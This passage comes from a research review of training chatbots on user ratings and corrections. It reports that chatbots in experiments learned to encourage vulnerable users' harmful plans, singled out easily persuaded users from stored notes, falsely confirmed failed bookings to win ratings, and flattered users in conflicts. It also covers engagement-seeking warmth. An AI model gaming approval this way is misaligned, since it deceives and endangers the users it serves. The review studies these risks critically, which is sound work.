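In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates them, and the system receives −100. But they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each one at +100. Take the reward for leaving him alone as 0. Over a single interaction, showing him a conspiracy theory loses 100. Two interactions break even, three earn 100, and ten earn 800. If the system discounts later rewards by a factor γ, as Tega did, and the interactions go on indefinitely, the total is

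$$-100+\frac{100\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is positive whenever γ is above 0.5. The system needs no instruction to change Bob's beliefs, because his beliefs are simply one of the things that determine its future reward.

Rewarding the system for only one reply at a time removes the incentive in Bob's case, which is to accept a lower rating now for higher ratings later. It doesn't remove the incentive to influence users in ways that raise the current reply's rating. In the therapy and political experiments, the chatbot wrote only one reply per conversation and still learned to endorse harmful plans. The advice conversations come closest to Bob's case, since the first reply could persuade a user to take a step that led to a higher rating for the second.

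Carroll and colleagues point out that shorter horizons can also encourage other kinds of influence. Suppose a chatbot falsely confirms a couple's restaurant booking, and they rate it 9 tonight but 1 when they arrive to find no table. If it had honestly reported the booking error, they would have rated it 3 tonight and 8 later, after booking somewhere else. The false confirmation therefore earns more reward if only tonight's rating counts, but honesty earns more if both ratings are added, with a total of 11 rather than 10.

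Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method. That is plausible, but the prediction about long horizons remains unconfirmed for chatbots. They cite earlier work on recommender systems in which the incentive to influence users did appear.

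Carroll and colleagues show that fixing the reward at the start, based on what people wanted before the system had any influence on them, can lock them into their original preferences. For example, a therapy chatbot that learns what a client approves of in the first week, when he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, would go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, a system that learned the preferences of someone who was already a conspiracy theorist would show him conspiracy theories forever.

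The difficulty is partly ethical. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them. No policy is best by both standards, and we can't use mathematics to decide whose preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

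### Whether simulated users are too easy to please

A language model told to play a vulnerable user may be far easier to win over than a person. In the therapy experiment, the researchers more or less wrote the result into the reward. They told the rating model, for example, that a user with a spending problem "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot's earlier safety training may not stop it from learning to give such encouragement when users reward it, but not how often real people would do so.

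The advice conversations are also artificial, because risky decisions always turned out enjoyable, at least in the short term. A real user who skips medication and feels ill the next day might rate the chatbot badly.

The booking result depends less on unusual users. The rating model was told only that the user disliked errors and long, repetitive replies, which is true of most people. Anyone who cannot see that a booking has failed is likely to prefer a confirmation to an apology. The tool failed every time, which is unrealistic, but a lower failure rate would not necessarily protect users, because the chatbot can use the error message to identify exactly when a false confirmation would earn a higher rating, just as it could use the notes on gullible users to identify whom to encourage.

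Real ratings are much rarer than simulated ones. But Chai's newest model handles about a billion messages a day, and at that volume a vulnerable 2% of users would send 20 million if they wrote as often as everyone else. If they rated one reply in a thousand, they would give 20,000 ratings a day. Even if only one in a hundred of these concerned a dangerous decision, a model would have 200 a day to learn from.

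Williams and colleagues had no real users, but they point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging them. They regard its result as a conservative estimate because they expect annotators to be harder to exploit than users. However, that study concerned factual and coding questions, and a person who overlooks a mistake in a program would not necessarily reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse.

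They also observe that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things occurred on Chai and Replika, two of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive at most, because companion apps may attract more vulnerable people than other chatbots do, and the companies may have done less safety training.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of the account. After OpenAI's April 2025 update, which used real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, ChatGPT's behaviour resembled a milder form of the therapy result, though nobody has shown that the chatbot singled out vulnerable users. In Yang and colleagues' study, open models acquired most of their tendency to give sycophantic advice before preference training. In the experiments with simulated users, by contrast, the same chatbot became harmful only after training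 on ratings, so the ratings must have caused the change.

A company could find out how common the problem is without training a harmful chatbot. Clinicians could read conversations that users have already rated, without seeing the ratings, and mark the harmful replies. The share of those replies with a thumbs-up would show how often users reward harm. The company could then check whether the chatbot's stored notes predict which users reward it, because the targeting in these experiments depended on some users rewarding harmful replies and on the notes revealing who they were.

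## Experiments on what users like and what is good for them

Williams and colleagues had to specify what their simulated users would like. Other researchers have studied real people, measuring both how they reacted to a chatbot and what happened to their judgment, relationships or wellbeing.

To show that training on approval would harm users, researchers need evidence that the replies people prefer make them worse off. A correlation can have other explanations. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, but lonely people may also spend more time with it. If people often give a thumbs-up to conversations that look harmful, they may like something else about those conversations, or the people who have them may be generous with ratings. Random assignment rules out explanations like these because it makes the groups alike on average in everything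 except the chatbot they get.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The best evidence that a reply users prefer can do harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Its three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, tested what happens when a chatbot advising people about personal conflicts tells them they behaved well.

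In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in each dispute, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic or a critical version of the model.

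Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour. They also rated the advice and how likely they were to return to the same adviser with similar questions. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic advice compared with critical advice, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute, live chat |
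|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these effects were statistically significant. Participants also trusted the sycophantic adviser's competence and honesty more. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

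Each participant in these experiments saw only one kind of advice, so nobody chose between the two. But the margin of error for the live chat implies that a random rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. That is slightly stronger than the preference for agreement in Anthropic's data, which was strong enough for training to magnify.

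The effect on people's judgment did not depend on a friendly tone. In the first experiment, the researchers wrote each reply in both a warm and a machine-like style, and the style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second, participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more, but it influenced their view of the dispute no more than a reply labelled as coming from an AI. Developers therefore could not expect to solve the problem by making the chatbot sound colder or reminding users that it is a machine.

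An exploratory analysis suggests one way the advice may affect users. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. After a quarrel with a flatmate over the washing-up, for example, a user may come away with good reasons for being annoyed without understanding why the flatmate is annoyed too.

However, the live chat compared a chatbot that always defended the user with one that always condemned them. The researchers told one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the difference in results may have come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty.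 The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

It is also unclear how many participants in the live chat should have apologised. The forum's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due in the imagined disputes, but nobody judged who was at fault in the live chat. One of the four kinds of conflict there was about excluding someone. For example, a woman who stopped inviting a friend who kept insulting her might be better off with the chatbot that told her she was right. The researchers also measured only what people intended to do after one conversation, so we do not know whether anyone's relationship got worse.

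The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models took the author's side 51% of the time on average. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently. But the experiments show that advice can distort people's view of a conflict while earning higher ratings. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the result can't be due to people who seek flattery choosing the sycophantic version.

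### Models that seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2,028 British adults talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, long enough to show whether people still liked it after a month.

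They did this with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to choosing each word. If *h* is a set of activations and *v* is the steering vector, the altered model uses

$$h'=h+\lambda v$$

where λ sets the strength of the trait. The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, from λ = −1, which was cold and formal, to λ = +1, which joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have lived through things. They preferred this method to written instructions because users cannot easily talk the model out of the trait and because its strength can vary in small steps. They also assigned people at random to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and to have a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

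The table compares versions that sought a relationship (λ above zero) with those that avoided one (λ below zero). Most measures run from 0 to 100. The last two combine standard questionnaires and are given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
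| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

People liked the warmer versions more but did not find them more helpful. They liked moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) most and also became most attached at that level, while the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a λ of about 0.28, and models have been becoming more relationship-seeking each year.

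In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Over time, participants found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Developers usually collect preferences from short, isolated conversations. In this trial, such ratings would have overstated the longer-term appeal of warmth almost threefold.

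Attachment, by contrast, grew. People felt sadder about conversations ending as the month went on, and this sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They also felt less understood by the chatbot than they had at first. Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, since people can go on wanting a thing they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues see early signs of that separation in these results.

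They found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would have shown both changes even if the two were unrelated. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and about one more for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional instead of political.

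The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour, since people may say they are sad out of politeness. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The 44% who did reported much more sadness about parting. But the relationship-seeking versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones, because the coldest version got a surprising number. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to that version felt worse afterwards.

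These results are not evidence that a warm chatbot made people unwell. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, and a gain of 0.05 SD would move a typical person only from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. A few vulnerable people could still have been harmed without much effect on the average, and four weeks may be too short for friendships to suffer. The trial does show that people can like a trait at first and grow attached to it without any measurable benefit to their wellbeing.

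The results for conversation topic were slightly more worrying. Averaged over the month, people who discussed emotional matters liked the chatbot about two points more, but their emotional health at the end was 0.06 SD lower than that of people who discussed politics. The difference in emotional health is small and only just significant (p = 0.033). It also concerns what people talked about, whereas training on ratings mostly changes how the chatbot replies to a given message.

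Talking about politics may have done people some good. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Compared with this group, a month of political conversations was associated with better emotional health, while a month of emotional conversations was associated with no change. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful. This comparison is weaker than those within each trial because they did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

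### Heavy users in a four-week ChatGPT trial

Another trial is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

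The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who used it for longer were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the month, socialised less, and had more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's scores at the start.

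If the paper's regression measures use in minutes, as its graphs do, each extra minute of daily use was associated with 0.10 points more dependence on a scale from 1 to 5 and 0.03 points more loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. Someone who chatted ten minutes a day longer than another participant would then score about one point higher on dependence and 0.3 points higher on loneliness.

The trial was randomised, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk. The result therefore shows that heavy users fared worse, but not that heavy use was the reason. Adjusting for starting scores accounts for people who were already lonely on the first day, but not for people whose lives changed during the month. If a man's partner leaves him in the second week, he may grow lonelier and also spend his evenings talking to ChatGPT. He would appear in the data as a heavy user who became lonelier,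 although the chatbot did not cause his loneliness and may even have helped.

The researchers did assign the voice and the topic. Participants with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for time spent. But because the voice affected time spent, this adjustment undoes part of the benefit of random assignment.

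Without the adjustment for length of use, the difference in dependence between the expressive voice and text may nearly disappear. At a given length of use, the expressive voice lowered dependence by 0.11 points compared with text. But people with that voice also talked for 1.8 minutes longer a day, which would be associated with about 0.18 points more dependence. Overall, dependence would then be about 0.07 points higher with the voice than with text, on a five-point scale. The effects of voice and topic are therefore still very uncertain.

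The trial also lacked a group that did not use a chatbot. Fang and colleagues found that participants across all conditions became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. Either change could have come from holidays or the time of year.

The correlation with heavy use still matters for training a chatbot on how long people talk to it. Rewarding longer conversations would favor whatever keeps people talking, but the people who talked longest in this trial had the worst scores on all four measures. Their long conversations were not a sign that they were doing well, whether the chatbot caused their problems or they came to it because of them.

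### Approval of risky conversations with Claude

Thumbs-up ratings can mislead in a similar way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, might weaken people's control over their own lives. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, define people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

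A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate each conversation from none to severe on three dimensions:

| Dimension | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Distorted value judgments | The user relies entirely on the chatbot to decide what is right |
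| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

In over 95% of test cases, the model's rating was within one level of a human's. That is reasonable agreement for a survey of this size, but the model's ratings of individual conversations may still be wrong.

The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Of the three severe categories, severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

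Distorted beliefs usually began with the user. Most often, the user looked to Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did, and the user built on the answer. Claude rarely invented false information outright. In some cases, people appeared to have ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs Claude had endorsed. In others, they sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, feeling that the words were not really their own.

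The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three dimensions and consistent across topics, so it does not arise merely because people rate relationship advice more kindly than computer code.

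This shows that approval and risk are correlated, but not that the approved reply did harm. For example, someone might ask Claude to write a message ending a relationship, send it unchanged and give a thumbs-up. A classifier might well flag the conversation, but the message may have said what the person meant, more kindly than they could have said it themselves. There is also no record of how the same person would have rated a reply that asked what they wanted to say. The rating applies to the whole conversation, so it may reflect relief at getting a hard task done.

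Among conversations with signs that something had already gone wrong, those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still got more approval than average. Those in which users seemed to have acted against their values, or accepted a moral judgment that was not their own, got much less. Part of that drop comes from the method, because Sharma and colleagues identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. But the difference also makes sense, because a user who has sent the wrong message may find out within minutes, while one who has come to believe a conspiracy theory feels better informed.

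The researchers also tested how training on such preferences might affect a model's replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then chose among the replies by best-of-N sampling, using a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless ones. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering.

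That is somewhat more reassuring than the thumbs-up data. Raw ratings from users might have pushed the chatbot towards disempowering replies, and this reward model did not. But it did not discourage them either, even though its training covered honesty and harmlessness. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference.

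The share of rated conversations with these risks rose during 2025, most sharply around June. The researchers could not tell whether newer models had changed users' behaviour, whether people had become more willing to confide in Claude, or whether different people had begun to leave ratings. For instance, as models make fewer basic errors, fewer people may leave ratings to report them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

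### Relief from loneliness

Other research is more favourable to companion chatbots. De Freitas, who co-wrote the working paper on companion apps that manipulate users who say goodbye, also co-wrote a study that found AI companions reduce loneliness. Fang and colleagues cite further studies in which people benefited from even short-term use.

These findings contradict the month-long trials less than they may seem to. Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots with one another, so their results would not show any relief that all of the chatbots gave. Fang and colleagues recorded a small average fall in loneliness but could not attribute it to ChatGPT. Their results rule out, at most, the claim that using a chatbot for a few minutes a day makes most people noticeably lonelier within a month.

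Chatbots can also give people real relief that doesn't last. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt about 2.5 points out of 100 better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a cold one. This advantage shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional or social health. A widower who feels less alone after each evening's chat has gained something, even if he scores as lonely as before on a questionnaire four weeks later. Whether the chats are good for him overall depends partly on how he would otherwise have spent those evenings.

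People's own accounts are often positive too. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of students who used the companion app Replika. Ninety per cent said they were lonely, and 90% said they received moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The survey shows that lonely students valued Replika, which deserves weight, but it doesn't show whether using the app made them less lonely.

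### The dispute over addiction

Dolan's article is mainly about a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies for evidence that people become attached or addicted to social robots and chatbots. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the evidence does not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

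Kirk and colleagues' participants may have become attached to the chatbot in the everyday sense without meeting the psychological definition. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, feels distressed when separated, and uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at parting and the wish to discuss problems with the chatbot, which cover only part of this definition. They did not test whether the chatbot gave people the confidence to try new things elsewhere.

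Dolan explains that problematic use means losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Frequent use or a habit of seeking reassurance is likewise not enough to count as addiction. A student who talks to a chatbot every night before bed may meet none of these conditions, while one who misses exams because she can't stop probably meets all of them.

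The review gives good reason to use the word "addiction" carefully, but it cannot show that chatbot addiction does not exist. It was not meant to include every relevant study, and the records of the original search had been lost, so the selection had to be reconstructed. It covered research on both robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025, when the technology changed greatly. Studies can also fail to demonstrate addiction because they were not designed to look for it.

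Researchers at the University of British Columbia took the opposite view in the same year. The university's press release, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, reports that they compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Users described role-play, close emotional bonds, and endless question-and-answer sessions. Some felt anxious when they tried to stop, or said their work, studies or relationships had suffered. One reported downloading the app again every time they deleted it.

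Like interviews, the posts give people's own accounts of what happened to them and why. But the researchers selected posts by people who called themselves addicted or feared that they were, so the sample would contain a great deal of distress whatever the experience of other users. It cannot show how common the problem is or whether a clinician would agree with the users' self-diagnosis. It also cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the loneliness many of them described.

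The posts are still evidence that some people feel unable to stop and suffer for it. Some credible cases are enough to show that a problem exists, but showing how often it occurs requires a representative sample, so the review and the Reddit study can both be right. Clinicians could interview a random sample of chatbot users, check for loss of control and harm, and follow them while they try to cut down.

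For a chatbot trained on user behaviour, the diagnosis matters less than how the system counts such people. A user who keeps reinstalling the app counts as a returning user in retention figures. Some of the pressure to stay also comes from design rather than training. UBC reports that when people try to delete their Character.AI account, a message warns them that they will lose "the love we shared". The company could remove that message without retraining anything.

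### The missing trial

None of these studies randomly assigned people to models trained on different feedback rewards and then tracked how those people fared. Cheng and colleagues used written instructions to make a chatbot approve or disapprove. Kirk and colleagues altered a model's activations, and Fang and colleagues varied the voice and the topic. Sharma and colleagues analyzed past conversations.

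Training on user feedback might strengthen flattery and warmth, as the GPT-4o update suggested. But an experiment that sets one trait to a chosen strength does not show how far training would change that trait, or what else would change with it. Meta's heart-trained assistant, for example, became more cheerful but also asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often. The cheerfulness might make users more attached, while the goodbyes might get them to log off sooner, so the net effect is hard to guess from experiments on warmth alone.

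Chai and Meta have already run part of this trial by randomly assigning users to chatbots shaped by different rewards, but they mostly reported measures of use or approval. A fuller version could train three copies of one model, rewarding one for thumbs-up, one for return visits and one for annotators' judgments. Consenting users would keep the same copy for several months, and researchers would ask them about loneliness, time with friends and decisions they had come to regret. Researchers would also keep asking people who stopped using the chatbot, since they may have left because it helped or because it did not.

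Such a trial would need to be large, because the effects on an average user may be small. Kirk and colleagues found a difference of 0.06 SD between emotional and political conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group, or fewer if they adjusted for wellbeing at the start. Chai's thirty-day tests had at least 10,000.

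## Learning from users' corrections and later judgments

A thumbs-up doesn't show why a user liked a reply, and users usually press it before they have acted on the reply. To address these weaknesses, researchers have proposed learning from what users write when a reply disappoints them, and asking for their judgment once they have seen how the advice turned out.

### From a correction to a training pair

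In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe work at Meta on training with users' written corrections. They had GPT-4o classify users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried the same task again with some feedback, such as "make them creative". Only 1.25% expressed praise. Corrections in WildChat are far more common than heart reactions at Meta.

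An invented example shows how a correction becomes training data. A man asks for a packing list for a weekend's walking in October, and the chatbot lists 45 items. He answers, "I have to carry all this, so cut it down." GPT-4o classifies his message as a new attempt with feedback. The chatbot, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, is then told to revise its first reply in light of his message, without mentioning the feedback, and to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. Its new list of 18 items becomes the preferred reply in a training pair, and the original list becomes the rejected reply.

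A reward model then scores both lists. The researchers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower than the original or more than 1 point higher. Pairs with such a large gap often come from vague requests. If the original scores 0.4, for example, they would keep a rewrite that scores 1.1 but not one that scores 1.6. They also drop pairs in which the original reply is very short or scores very badly.

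The chatbot learns from the remaining pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the following value as large as possible:

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x,p)}\right]\right)$$

Here *y*⁺ is the rewrite, *y*⁻ is the original, *p* is a summary of the user's preferences, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in KTO. The value rises as the rewrite becomes more probable relative to the original. The conversation *x* stops before the original reply, so the chatbot's input during this step doesn't include the complaint, and it learns to give the shorter list the first time.

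### A reward for each user

A language model writes the summary *p*, which Jin and colleagues call a persona, by reading the user's past messages and listing up to five points about how the person likes the assistant to respond. The walker's persona might include a preference for short answers and metric units. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to want full, informative answers and 36% concise ones.

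The persona also allows training on requests that drew no correction. For each request, the chatbot generates 64 replies, and a reward model scores them with the persona as part of its input. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the training pair.

To test both methods, the researchers held back the last five conversations of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new reply with ChatGPT's original reply. The table shows how often the new reply won.

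| Training | Fits the persona | Follows instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Fresh replies, written without the correction | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the correction | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the persona | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the persona | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Both methods beat their baselines, but the baselines achieved most of the same improvement. Training on fresh replies, written by a model that never saw the user's complaint, achieved about 70% of the overall gain from training on guided rewrites. A reward model without the persona achieved about 80% of the gain from one with it.

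Ten people also judged 50 replies each, preferring one trained model to the untrained one 73% of the time and the other 74%. Jin and colleagues report no human comparison with the baselines, so these figures do not show how much the corrections or the personas contributed.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama. The users' criticisms therefore referred to replies that were no longer in the data. For example, if ChatGPT's packing list had 45 items and Llama's had 20, the complaint about length would lead the chatbot to shorten a list that was already short. Such mismatches may help explain why filtering mattered so much. Without it, guided rewrites improved the overall win rate by only 2.5 points.

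### How reliable follow-up messages are

It can be hard to tell whether a message is a correction. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it. GPT-4o classified the second question as feedback on the first answer, but the user may have just become curious.

To measure this problem, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and then asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. Only 61% of the messages it picked out contained feedback, and it found 36% of all the messages that did. Jin and colleagues used a larger model and different categories, so their error rate may be lower.

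Praise can also be an unreliable training signal. On a site where people go to test chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for going along with an attempt to get around its safety rules. Training on that praise would reward the model for complying. But in WildChat, where people mostly had everyday tasks, the requests that led to praise were higher quality than average.

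They also tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model write a better reply. GPT-4o-mini wrote one new reply using the complaint and another from scratch, and a reward model compared the two. The reply that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it was given only the original request. Training on the two kinds of reply gave mixed results. On a test of short questions, Vicuna 7B, a small model, scored 6.09 before training, 6.38 after training on replies written from scratch and 6.86 after training on replies that used the complaint. On longer, more precise requests, training on replies written from scratch raised its score from 26.0 to 28.0, while training on replies that used the complaint lowered it to 23.4.

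Liu and colleagues suggest that guided replies teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which interferes when a request is already clear. In the packing list example, the walker has to carry everything, and a model that learns this might assume the same of the next person to ask, who may be travelling by car.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that earlier tests underrated corrections because language models are poor judges of them. They took good answers to technical questions and introduced one error into each, such as deleting the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts. Two models then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of help. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

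| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| States that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row carries about as much information as a thumbs-down. For the smaller model, this feedback raised the share of errors fixed by 10 percentage points, while a full explanation raised it by 32. This is good evidence that words can carry much more useful information than a button press.

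In tests using complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. But when only the reply guided by feedback had solved the problem, a stronger Gemini model preferred that reply in 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. Liu and colleagues' reward model may have made the same mistake, which would have hidden some of the benefit of feedback.

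The figures for real conversations need caution because a language model also judged whether each reply had solved the problem. Its judgments agreed well with a human's on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). For the real complaints, solving the problem also meant doing what the user asked, so a reply that gave in to a mistaken user would count as a success.

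Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already removed complaints that reflected personal taste or circumstances, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Their classifier labeled only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that should change the answer for everyone. About half of all corrections would therefore teach a general chatbot something wrong for other users, unless it could identify which users each correction applies to.

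### When a correction makes the reply worse

Of the four reasons approval can differ from welfare, corrections do most to address the unrepresentative sample, because many more people correct a chatbot than rate it. The variety of users also matters. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, data from 1,268 people produced a better chatbot than the same amount of data from ten. But users who give up and leave still contribute nothing, and the researchers kept only data from people who had at least three conversations and gave meaningful feedback.

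Users sometimes make corrections after seeing the consequences of a response, as when a programmer reports that the code crashed. But most corrections come during the conversation, before the user has acted on the response by, for example, sending a drafted letter or taking a suggested medicine.

Misinformed users are a greater problem, because the chatbot rewrites its reply to suit them. In a harmless case from WildChat, a user asked for a 2,000-word essay and later complained, "i said 2000 + word". A user who believes that antibiotics cure colds could do more damage. If he objects that they have always worked for him, the rewritten reply may tell him to ask for antibiotics, and training on the pair of replies would then teach the chatbot to prefer the false one. The rewriting instruction mentions safety but does not require the model to check whether the user is right. The filter might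 reject the rewrite, provided the reward model detects the error and gives it more weight than the user's preferences.

A persona can also make a chatbot agree with the user more. If a user often objects when challenged, their persona may come to include "prefers supportive answers". The reward model then scores supportive replies higher, and the user has less and less reason to object. This would count as an improvement on Jin and colleagues' test, which partly measures how well a reply fits the persona. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot used very similar notes about users to identify those who would reward harmful advice.

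An accurate persona could also increase a user's reliance on a chatbot. A persona of the woman who has a chatbot draft her messages to her family would record that she likes finished text she can send unchanged. A chatbot trained on this persona would stop asking what she wants to say. Developers could limit personas to preferences about form, such as length and units, and leave out how much a user likes to be agreed with. This would lose some of the benefit of personas but make it harder for the chatbot to learn which users to flatter.

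### Learning from criticism word by word

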